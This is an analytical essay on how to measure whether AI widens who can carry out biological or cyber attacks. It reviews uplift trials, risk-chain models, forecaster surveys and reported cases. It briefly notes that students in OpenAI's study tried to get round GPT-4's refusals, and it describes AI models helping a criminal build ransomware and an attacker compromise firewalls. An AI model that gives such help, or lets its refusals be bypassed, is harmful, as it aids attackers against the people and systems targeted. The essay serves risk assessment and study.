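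Anthropic decided to treat the result as notable if the group with AI averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. A threshold on the mean can give the wrong answer in both directions. If all 12 people had one critical failure each, the mean would be 1.0 and the result would count as notable, though no protocol would work. If nine people had none and the other three had eight each, the mean would be 2.0 and the result would not count as notable, despite the nine protocols without a critical failure. Counting the people with no critical failures would avoid both mistakes.

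In its second trial, Anthropic gave ten biologists Mythos Preview and up to 16 hours to write a plan for a catastrophic biological agent, then counted the plans that met its criteria. One plan would have been enough if graders judged that the model had substantially improved it, that it was credibly executable, and that it was clearly better than what earlier models had produced. No plan qualified, and the graders found technical gaps in even the best ones.

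This rule matches the danger better than a mean does, but it is unreliable with only ten people. If one biologist in twenty could have written such a plan, a group of ten would include at least one only about 40% of the time. All ten had the model, so the trial also can't show how many would have succeeded without it.

Both results are for an older model. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5. In its system card, the company concludes that the model falls short of its threshold for novel weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

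In an earlier red-team study from RAND, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), AI access by contrast barely changed the average score. Teams planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet plus one of two language models. On average, plans written with one model scored slightly worse than internet-only plans and plans written with the other scored slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. Even with AI, the plans had major flaws that made success extremely unlikely.

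The averages led to the right conclusion here, but the low quality of all the plans is better evidence that AI hadn't enabled anyone. Small differences between averages are weaker evidence, because equal means can hide very different numbers of successful plans. A reader should therefore look at the level of the scores as well as the gain. RAND also scored teams, so its results are weak evidence of how many people could plan an attack alone. The study used public models that refused some requests, which probably made them look less helpful than they could have been.

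### OpenAI's count of high scores

In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI reported the mean and also analysed high scores. The study is two and a half years old and tested GPT-4, so its results are mainly of historical interest, but few developers have analysed their data this way since.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from choosing an idea to releasing the agent. Graders who didn't know which answers came from people with AI scored each answer's accuracy from 1 to 10.

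With GPT-4, mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness, a separate mark for practical detail, was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 points higher for students. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons, though the gain in total accuracy would have been significant without the adjustment.

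Those gains are compatible with almost any crossing rate. If marks are whole numbers and AI made no answer worse, a mean gain of 0.88 could come from as many as 88 in every 100 answers rising from 7 to a threshold of 8. It could also come with no answers crossing the threshold, if all the improvement was among answers that had scored 2 or 3 and stayed below 8.

OpenAI recognised this and said its analysis of means could not show how many more answers reached a worrying level. It instead counted the participants who scored at least 8 on each task. More people did so with GPT-4 on almost every task, but the differences weren't significant. For the experts, a threshold of 7 gave similar results. At thresholds of 9 and 10, too few people passed any task except the first for a useful comparison.

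With 25 people in each arm, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference. If a fifth of the people without AI scored 8 or more on a task, the share with AI would have to reach about 52% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, by the formula used earlier. Adjusting for testing five tasks in two groups would push that figure higher. OpenAI argued that the usual statistical rules suit safety tests badly, because they mainly limit false alarms, and a missed danger may do much more harm. That is reasonable, but looser rules won't make up for such a small sample. A team that accepts more false alarms will detect more real effects, but it will also have to act on many false ones.

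OpenAI wrote that in principle only a full 10 means someone has completed the step, and that it set the threshold at 8 because scores close to 10 might also deserve concern. On four of the five tasks, almost nobody in either arm scored a 10. An 8 means more here than it would on most scales, because anyone who missed a basic step earned nothing for the more advanced steps that depended on it. But an answer with an 8 still lacks something, and nobody tested whether the missing part would make the step fail.

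OpenAI also couldn't count people who passed the whole chain. To avoid teaching anyone a complete method, it based each task on a different biological agent, so five good answers from one person didn't add up to one plan. The precaution was sensible, but it means the study can only show how AI affected separate steps.

The experts gained more than the students, but they also used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions. The students used the ordinary version and spent a good deal of time trying to get round its refusals. We therefore can't tell how much of the experts' larger gain came from their expertise and how much from the less restricted model, which weakens it as evidence that trained people benefit first.

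### What a report should publish

Outsiders depend heavily on how a few developers report a few small trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, whose groups had 8 to 10 people. The list evidently left out OpenAI's 2024 study. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of a later Anthropic model, finds that most of the company's case for low risk depends on weaknesses the model showed in tests with human participants.

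Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold tasks and marking schemes, since both could help an attacker. Counts of people are much less sensitive. OpenAI kept its tasks and marking schemes secret and still published how many participants reached each threshold. A report on an uplift study should give:

- the number of people or teams in each arm, and how many answers each one contributed;
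- the competence threshold, when the team chose it, and why a person who reaches it could do the task;
- the number of people in each arm who reached it, even if that number is zero, with an interval;
- the same counts at a few lower and higher thresholds;
- the number of people who passed every task, as well as the number who passed each one;
- the mean and standard deviation for each arm, per person, with the lowest and highest possible scores;
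- each person's score, without names, or at least the number of people in each band of scores;
- the same figures for trained people who did the same tasks with the same time limit.

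## From a share of novices to a number of capable actors

A crossing rate describes the people in a trial. A government wants to know how many people outside the trial could now do harm. That also depends on how many want to, how many of those try, and what stands in their way once they have the skill. The simplest calculation multiplies these together:

successful actors = people with intent × share who try × crossing rate × share who pass the remaining barriers

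The remaining barriers are those that participants did not have to overcome in the trial. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, so for its trial these barriers include money, equipment, secrecy and the release.

If AI changes only the crossing rate, the number of successful actors changes in the same proportion. But AI might change the other factors too. More people may try if success looks more likely, and a chatbot that helps with planning may get more of them past the remaining barriers. If AI raised each of the last three factors by 30%, the number of successful actors would rise by a factor of 2.2, while a trial would measure only the 30% rise in the crossing rate.

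Each factor has to apply to the people who completed the previous step. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research nonprofit GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimates that about 20% of novices in general could obtain materials, set up a laboratory and avoid detection. Novices who have already succeeded at the laboratory work are probably more capable and persistent than most, so he raises the figure for them. His tables give the raised figure as 26% in one place and 33% in another.

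### From the trial's interval to a range of people

In the Active Site trial, the AI arm's crossing rate for the three core tasks was 1.4 percentage points below the control arm's, with an interval from −9.9 to +6.9 points. To convert this difference into a number of people, suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people want to do the harm and one in ten makes a serious attempt. The example also uses the control arm's crossing rate of 6.6% and Righetti's lower figure of 26% for the remaining barriers.

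| | Without AI | Change at the low end | Change as observed | Change at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who try | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the threshold | 66 | −99 | −14 | +69 |
| Also pass the remaining barriers | 17 | −26 | −4 | +18 |

The low end is impossible if the control rate is 6.6%, because AI can't stop 99 people from crossing when only 66 would have crossed without it. A fall of 9.9 points would require a true control rate of at least 9.9%, which the trial also allows. If the rate is fixed at 6.6%, AI could at most reduce the number of successful actors from 17 to zero. The result is therefore compatible with anything from no successful actors to about 35, twice as many as without AI.

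Using the risk ratio, whose interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, gives between 4 and 45 successful actors. The two ranges are similar because the example assumes that offenders succeed as often as the trial's participants. The choice between adding a risk difference and multiplying by a risk ratio matters much more if only 0.5% of offenders, or 5 out of 1,000 who try, would cross the threshold without AI. Adding 6.9 percentage points raises the 5 to 74, while multiplying by 2.62 raises it to 13.

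The smaller figure is more plausible. On a normal curve, a uniform gain of 0.4 standard deviations would raise a 6.6% crossing rate by 6.9 percentage points, but would raise a 0.5% rate only to about 1.5%, or 15 people in 1,000. An analyst who expects offenders to be much weaker than the trial's participants should apply the ratio, or a shift like this one, rather than the percentage-point increase.

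The size of the answer depends entirely on the invented numbers. If 100,000 people had the intent, every figure in the table would be ten times larger. The trial puts bounds on the proportional change in the number of successful actors, but estimating how many people have the intent requires other evidence.

### Paid volunteers and real offenders

The calculation also assumes that offenders would cross the threshold as often as paid volunteers. Righetti's evidence suggests that offenders give up more easily. He looked at how long past attackers spent preparing, and at what experts and experienced forecasters expected of people trying to make a biological weapon. He concluded that about half of them drop out each time the effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year.

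By that rule, about half of offenders would still be at work after eight weeks, compared with 128 of the 153 volunteers (84%). Of the control-arm volunteers who stayed, 7.8% succeeded at all three core tasks. If half the offenders stayed and did equally well, 3.9% of those who started would succeed.

How soon people give up also affects how much AI helps them. The people Righetti surveyed put a science or engineering graduate's chance of making influenza at 0.8% after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Combined with the drop-out rates, these figures imply that 85% of successes would come from the minority who last at least six months. An AI system that got people to the same point in three months would help many who would otherwise have quit. The Active Site trial found that AI saved people about six days on cell culture. Volunteers paid by the hour had little reason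 to quit over six days, but offenders might quit, so a gain in speed could raise offenders' crossing rate even if it barely raised the volunteers'.

Other differences would make offenders more successful. The trial accepted volunteers who met its entry criteria, whereas a person who starts a year-long project alone has presumably decided that they can finish it. Offenders can also work in groups and choose the version of the task that suits their skills. But unlike the trial's participants, they have to protect themselves from a dangerous virus and use models that may refuse to help. According to Hindustan Times, no published experiment has yet shown whether AI helps people make viruses or bacteria that cause disease.

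There is a little direct evidence on how often offenders succeed. Righetti uses a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. The rate was 26% for people acting alone and 20% for biological agents. These rates are probably too high to use here, because plots that fail quietly never reach a database, and obtaining a toxin is easier than building a virus.

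### How the number of steps decides who succeeds

A single figure for "the remaining barriers" combines many separate things that have to go right. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled the whole path from intention to biological attack as a chain of steps to find out whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or the small number who are well resourced.

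In the model, an actor has to pass every step. The chance of passing each step is assumed to rise with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, so weak actors nearly always fail, strong ones nearly always pass, and the chance climbs steeply in between. The number of actors is assumed to fall with power according to a power law, so there are a great many weak actors and very few strong ones.

In an invented example, a million weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing any step, and a hundred strong actors each have a 90% chance.

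| Steps in the chain | Successes among 1,000,000 weak actors | Successes among 100 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 81 |
| 4 | 100 | 66 |
| 5 | 10 | 59 |
| 6 | 1 | 53 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 43 |

Weak actors outnumber strong ones ten thousand to one, but almost every success comes from the strong group when there are six steps, and most come from the weak group when there are four. *Who Should We Fear More* reaches the same conclusion for the full model. If an attack happened, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, but weaker actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

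AI could shorten the chain by doing some of the steps for people. If it took over two of the six steps entirely, the number of successful weak actors in the example would rise from 1 to 100. It could also make every step easier. Doubling the weak actors' chance at each of the six steps, from 10% to 20%, would multiply their successes by 2⁶, or 64, although a trial of just one step would show a risk ratio of 2.

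Sandberg and Nelson also found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one has the largest effect on how many actors succeed. If only 1 weak actor in 100,000 can complete one of the steps, at most ten of the million can finish, even if AI makes the other five steps trivial. In the Active Site trial's chain, better advice on cloning would therefore raise the number of people who finish more than further help with cell culture would.

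Montague (2023) reads Sandberg and Nelson differently, as arguing that graduate students and amateur biologists, as a class, pose most of the danger. The paper's abstract supports that reading only for short chains of steps. Montague adds that Sandberg and Nelson themselves say one much harder step might overturn their conclusion about which actors pose the greatest threat.

The invented example understates weak actors' chances because it treats them all as identical. People who do well at one step tend to do well at others, as they did in the Active Site trial, so a few unusually able people in the weak group could account for nearly all its successes in a chain of eight steps.

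### An estimate for biological attacks

Righetti put real estimates into such a chain. He considered attacks in which one to five people build a known virus and cause an epidemic that kills at least 10,000. He divided the people who could afford the equipment into those with a doctorate in laboratory biology (about 150,000 worldwide), those with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (20 million), and everyone else (200 million).

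He then imagined a trial which found that AI raised the share of the science graduates who could make an influenza virus within three months from 1% to 11%, and enabled them to write attack plans that national security experts judged satisfactory. He assumed that the same AI system would raise the success rate from 20% to 40% for people with doctorates and from 0.1% to 1% for everyone else.

Multiplying his central estimates gives this table. "Able" people could both make the virus and pass the operational barriers.

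| Group | Able without AI | Able with AI | Attempts by able people per 1,000 years, without AI | Attempts by able people per 1,000 years, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 20,000 | 40,000 | 6 | 12 |
| Science graduates | 52,000 | 572,000 | 1.6 | 34 |
| Everyone else | 52,000 | 520,000 | 0.5 | 10 |
| **All** | **124,000** | **1,132,000** | **8** | **57** |

Righetti's totals differ slightly because he repeatedly drew each factor at random from a range. By that method, the number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to 1.05%.

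In the table, the number of able people rises about ninefold but the number of attacks only about sevenfold, because AI mostly adds people from groups that rarely attempt one. Righetti thinks that people with biology doctorates are ten times as likely as science graduates to attempt such an attack, since they know it is possible and expect to succeed. Without AI, they make up only 16% of able people but account for about three quarters of the attempts.

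Even the sevenfold rise depends on Righetti's assumption that AI would double the share of people without doctorates who try, because a better chance of success would tempt more of them. Without that doubling, attempts by able people would rise only about fourfold, from 8 to 34 per 1,000 years. No laboratory trial can test the assumption, because everyone in a trial has already agreed to attempt the task.

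Righetti's estimate is very uncertain. His 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI runs from 0.15%, which equals his central estimate without AI, to about 13%. Five superforecasters and six subject specialists reviewed the model and gave a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, close to his own estimate.

His scenario needs a gain of 10 percentage points, and the upper end of the Active Site interval is 6.9. Mid-2025 models therefore probably did not provide that large a gain, especially since making an influenza virus from start to finish is harder than the trial's three separate exercises. However, the trial allowed eight weeks, while the scenario allows three months.

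### Counting attackers in cybercrime

Cyberattacks are far more common than biological ones, so a modeller can start from records of what attackers already do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, each for a different kind of attack. Every model multiplies four factors:

yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

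Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for attackers without AI, using threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. To estimate the chance of success, they broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Then they asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on two hacking benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one of the nine risk models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight, the team experimented with using language models in place of experts.

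The AI systems of the time raised expected harm in seven of the nine models. All four factors contributed to the increase, and AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or strong ones more than weak ones. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

Wider participation means more attackers, and the experts' estimates of that factor were among those that varied most. They agreed much more closely on the chance of success, which can only lie between 0 and 1. Language models playing experts predicted smaller increases than the human experts in the number of attackers and the other quantities. None of the inputs is a measured threshold-crossing rate. The benchmarks test what an AI system can do alone, and the experts had to guess how many more attackers that would add.

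The four factors help to separate wider participation from other effects of AI. Suppose that 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year and 5% of attempts succeed, which gives 50 successful attacks. The total reaches 100 if the number of attackers doubles, if the same attackers make twice as many attempts, or if they succeed twice as often. Only the first of these changes means that more people can do harm, but the count of successful attacks is the same for all three.

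### What forecasters made of the trial

Another way to get from a crossing rate to a risk is to ask people with good judgement. Parry and colleagues, of the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the risk before and after they learned the Active Site result.

| | Success with the internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
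| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest from the truth, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard it is for beginners. But there were only 17 of them, and the differences between groups could be due to chance.

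Their forecast probabilities of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, given three hypothetical results of a repeat trial, lie close to a straight line. The line in the last column starts at 0.2% and rises by 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point of novices who succeed.

| Novices with AI who succeed | Median forecast of an outbreak | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
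| 50% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

A fivefold rise in the crossing rate only about doubled the forecast. Other barriers, such as the rarity of people who want to cause an outbreak, explain why the forecasts are small, but not why they rose less than the crossing rate. If every outbreak came from a novice and the other factors in the chain stayed fixed, five times as many capable novices would mean five times the risk, however rare the intent.

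The straight line suggests a better explanation: a risk of about 0.2% would remain even if no novice could do the tasks. The forecast covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and trained people and governments can cause either without help from a chatbot. On this reading, novices account for 0.1 percentage points of the 0.3% forecast, and their contribution rises fivefold, to 0.5 points, when the crossing rate rises to 25%. Three rounded medians aren't enough to show that forecasters reasoned this way. Some may also have thought, like Righetti, that the newly capable people would be less inclined to attack, or doubted that success in a supplied laboratory means much outside it.

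After learning the actual result, 65 of the forecasters answered again: 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By the straight line, learning that 5% of novices succeed after expecting 27% should cut the forecast by more than half, so the forecasters changed their forecasts less than their hypothetical answers imply. That may be reasonable, since a trial of mid-2025 models is weaker evidence about 2028 than a repeat with newer models would be.

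They expected little improvement soon. Their median forecast for novices with AI was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Active Site's follow-up, which Hindustan Times says is due later this year, will test the 2026 forecast.

### Low-skilled offenders who have used AI

The chain calculations concern what could happen. Whether participation has already widened is a question about offenders, and the best-documented cases come from cybercrime.

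Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one of the clearest cases, in which a criminal used the company's model Claude to develop, market and distribute several versions of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The criminal first advertised it on the dark web in January 2025 and charged other criminals $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person "appears to have been dependent on AI to develop functional malware".

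If that is right, AI turned someone who couldn't write ransomware into someone who could sell it. But this is the company's own inference about what the person could have done without help, so it is uncertain. People who can't code could already buy ransomware, so AI may have added a seller without increasing the number of people able to launch an attack. The advertisements also don't show how many buyers used the product.

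The other case is larger. In February 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, reported that an attacker with limited technical skills had compromised more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices that control the traffic into a network, in more than 55 countries. The attacker used several commercial AI services at every stage of the campaign, which ran from 11 January to 18 February. Amazon thought the attacker spoke Russian and wanted money, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls*.

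The attacker got in by guessing weak passwords and found no new weakness in the firewalls. Owners had left the management pages open to the internet without a second login check. Guessing weak passwords takes little skill, but AI seems to have added the ability to do it across 55 countries in under six weeks. In the cyber-risk model's terms, this is stronger evidence that AI increases the number of attempts per attacker than that it increases the number of attackers.

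Accounts of the case differ. CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls* reports that the attacker may have been a small group. CybersecAsia quotes a "low-to-medium" rating of the attacker's skills, which is some way above a novice. It also writes that the attacker "attempted to compromise" the firewalls, while AWS counts them as compromised.

Amazon's security chief told CRN that the case was "part of a pattern" in which AI is "lowering the barrier to entry" for attackers. He may be right, and Amazon sees far more attacks than any academic researcher does, but a pattern of cases like these would appear even if the number of attackers had not grown.

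### What would show that participation had widened

Suppose a security company could see every offender in some kind of crime before and after AI tools became common. Two different histories could produce the same number of AI cases.

| | Before AI | After AI, participation unchanged | After AI, participation widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| All offenders | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Offenders with little skill | 400 | 400 | 600 |
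| Offenders with little skill who use AI | 0 | 200 | 200 |

In both histories, the company sees cases of low-skilled offenders using AI rise from zero to 200. If participation is unchanged, these are existing offenders who started using AI, as most other people did in the same years, and if it has widened, they are new offenders. Telling the two apart requires a count of all low-skilled offenders, including those who don't use AI, and the same count from an earlier period.

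Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's report covers the ransomware seller, fraud by North Korean workers, and a Chinese attacker who used Claude at almost every stage of an operation. A case is more likely to be published if the company's staff noticed it and found it striking, which favors cases where an unskilled person did something difficult. A random sample of detected cases would be much more useful because it would avoid this selection.

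A rise in the number of first-time offenders each year, together with a fall in their skill when they begin, would come close to showing that participation had widened. Either change alone could have another cause. First-time offenders might increase because a crime became more profitable and attracted skilled people. Average skill might fall because the police caught the experts. If 300 skilled offenders left the first column of the table, the low-skilled share would rise from 40% to 57% without anyone new joining.

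Skill at entry has become harder to judge because AI systems now write code for novices, and an analyst who rates attackers by the quality of their code will mistake many novices for professionals. Better evidence would come from what the person did when a tool failed or, after an arrest, from their education, work history and earlier online activity. The analysts who rate these records should not know whether the case came before or after AI tools spread, for the same reason that Active Site hid the study arms from its assessors.

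Most offenders never get caught, so a rise in arrests may only reflect better policing. A method that ecologists use to count animals can help estimate the total number of offenders. Suppose that police records identify 200 offenders and a separate search of criminal forums identifies 300, with 30 people on both lists. The police have found 10% of the forum list, so if they find offenders in general at that rate, there are about 2,000 in all. This estimate is too low if people on one list are more likely to be on the other. That is probably true of careless novices, so the method could undercount a wave of new low-skilled offenders.

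Crime changes for many reasons, so even a good count can't isolate AI's effect without a comparison. Researchers could compare crimes where AI offers a lot of help with crimes where it offers little. If the number of first-time offenders rose by 40% in the first group and 15% in the second, the 25-point difference would be a rough estimate of AI's effect, provided that both numbers would have changed by the same percentage without AI. That assumption would be more plausible if the two numbers had changed at similar rates in the years before AI tools spread.

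None of this works for biological attacks, because they are too rare for counts to be informative. Righetti estimates that the risk of such an epidemic would be 1.05% a year after AI had multiplied it by seven. At that rate, there would still be a 50% chance of seeing none for 66 years.

Failed attempts should be more common. If Righetti's rates of intent also apply to people without the skill, they imply two or three serious attempts a year worldwide, nearly all of them hopeless. The database he consulted lists 13 people who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about one every two and a half years. Either his rates are too high or the public record misses most attempts. There is some evidence that it misses many. Public sources list about eight incidents in the United States this century involving ricin, a poison made from castor beans, but some specialists told Righetti that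 the true number is more than ten a year. American police forces have no general duty to report ideologically motivated plots that they stop locally, so a rise in failed attempts could go unnoticed for years.
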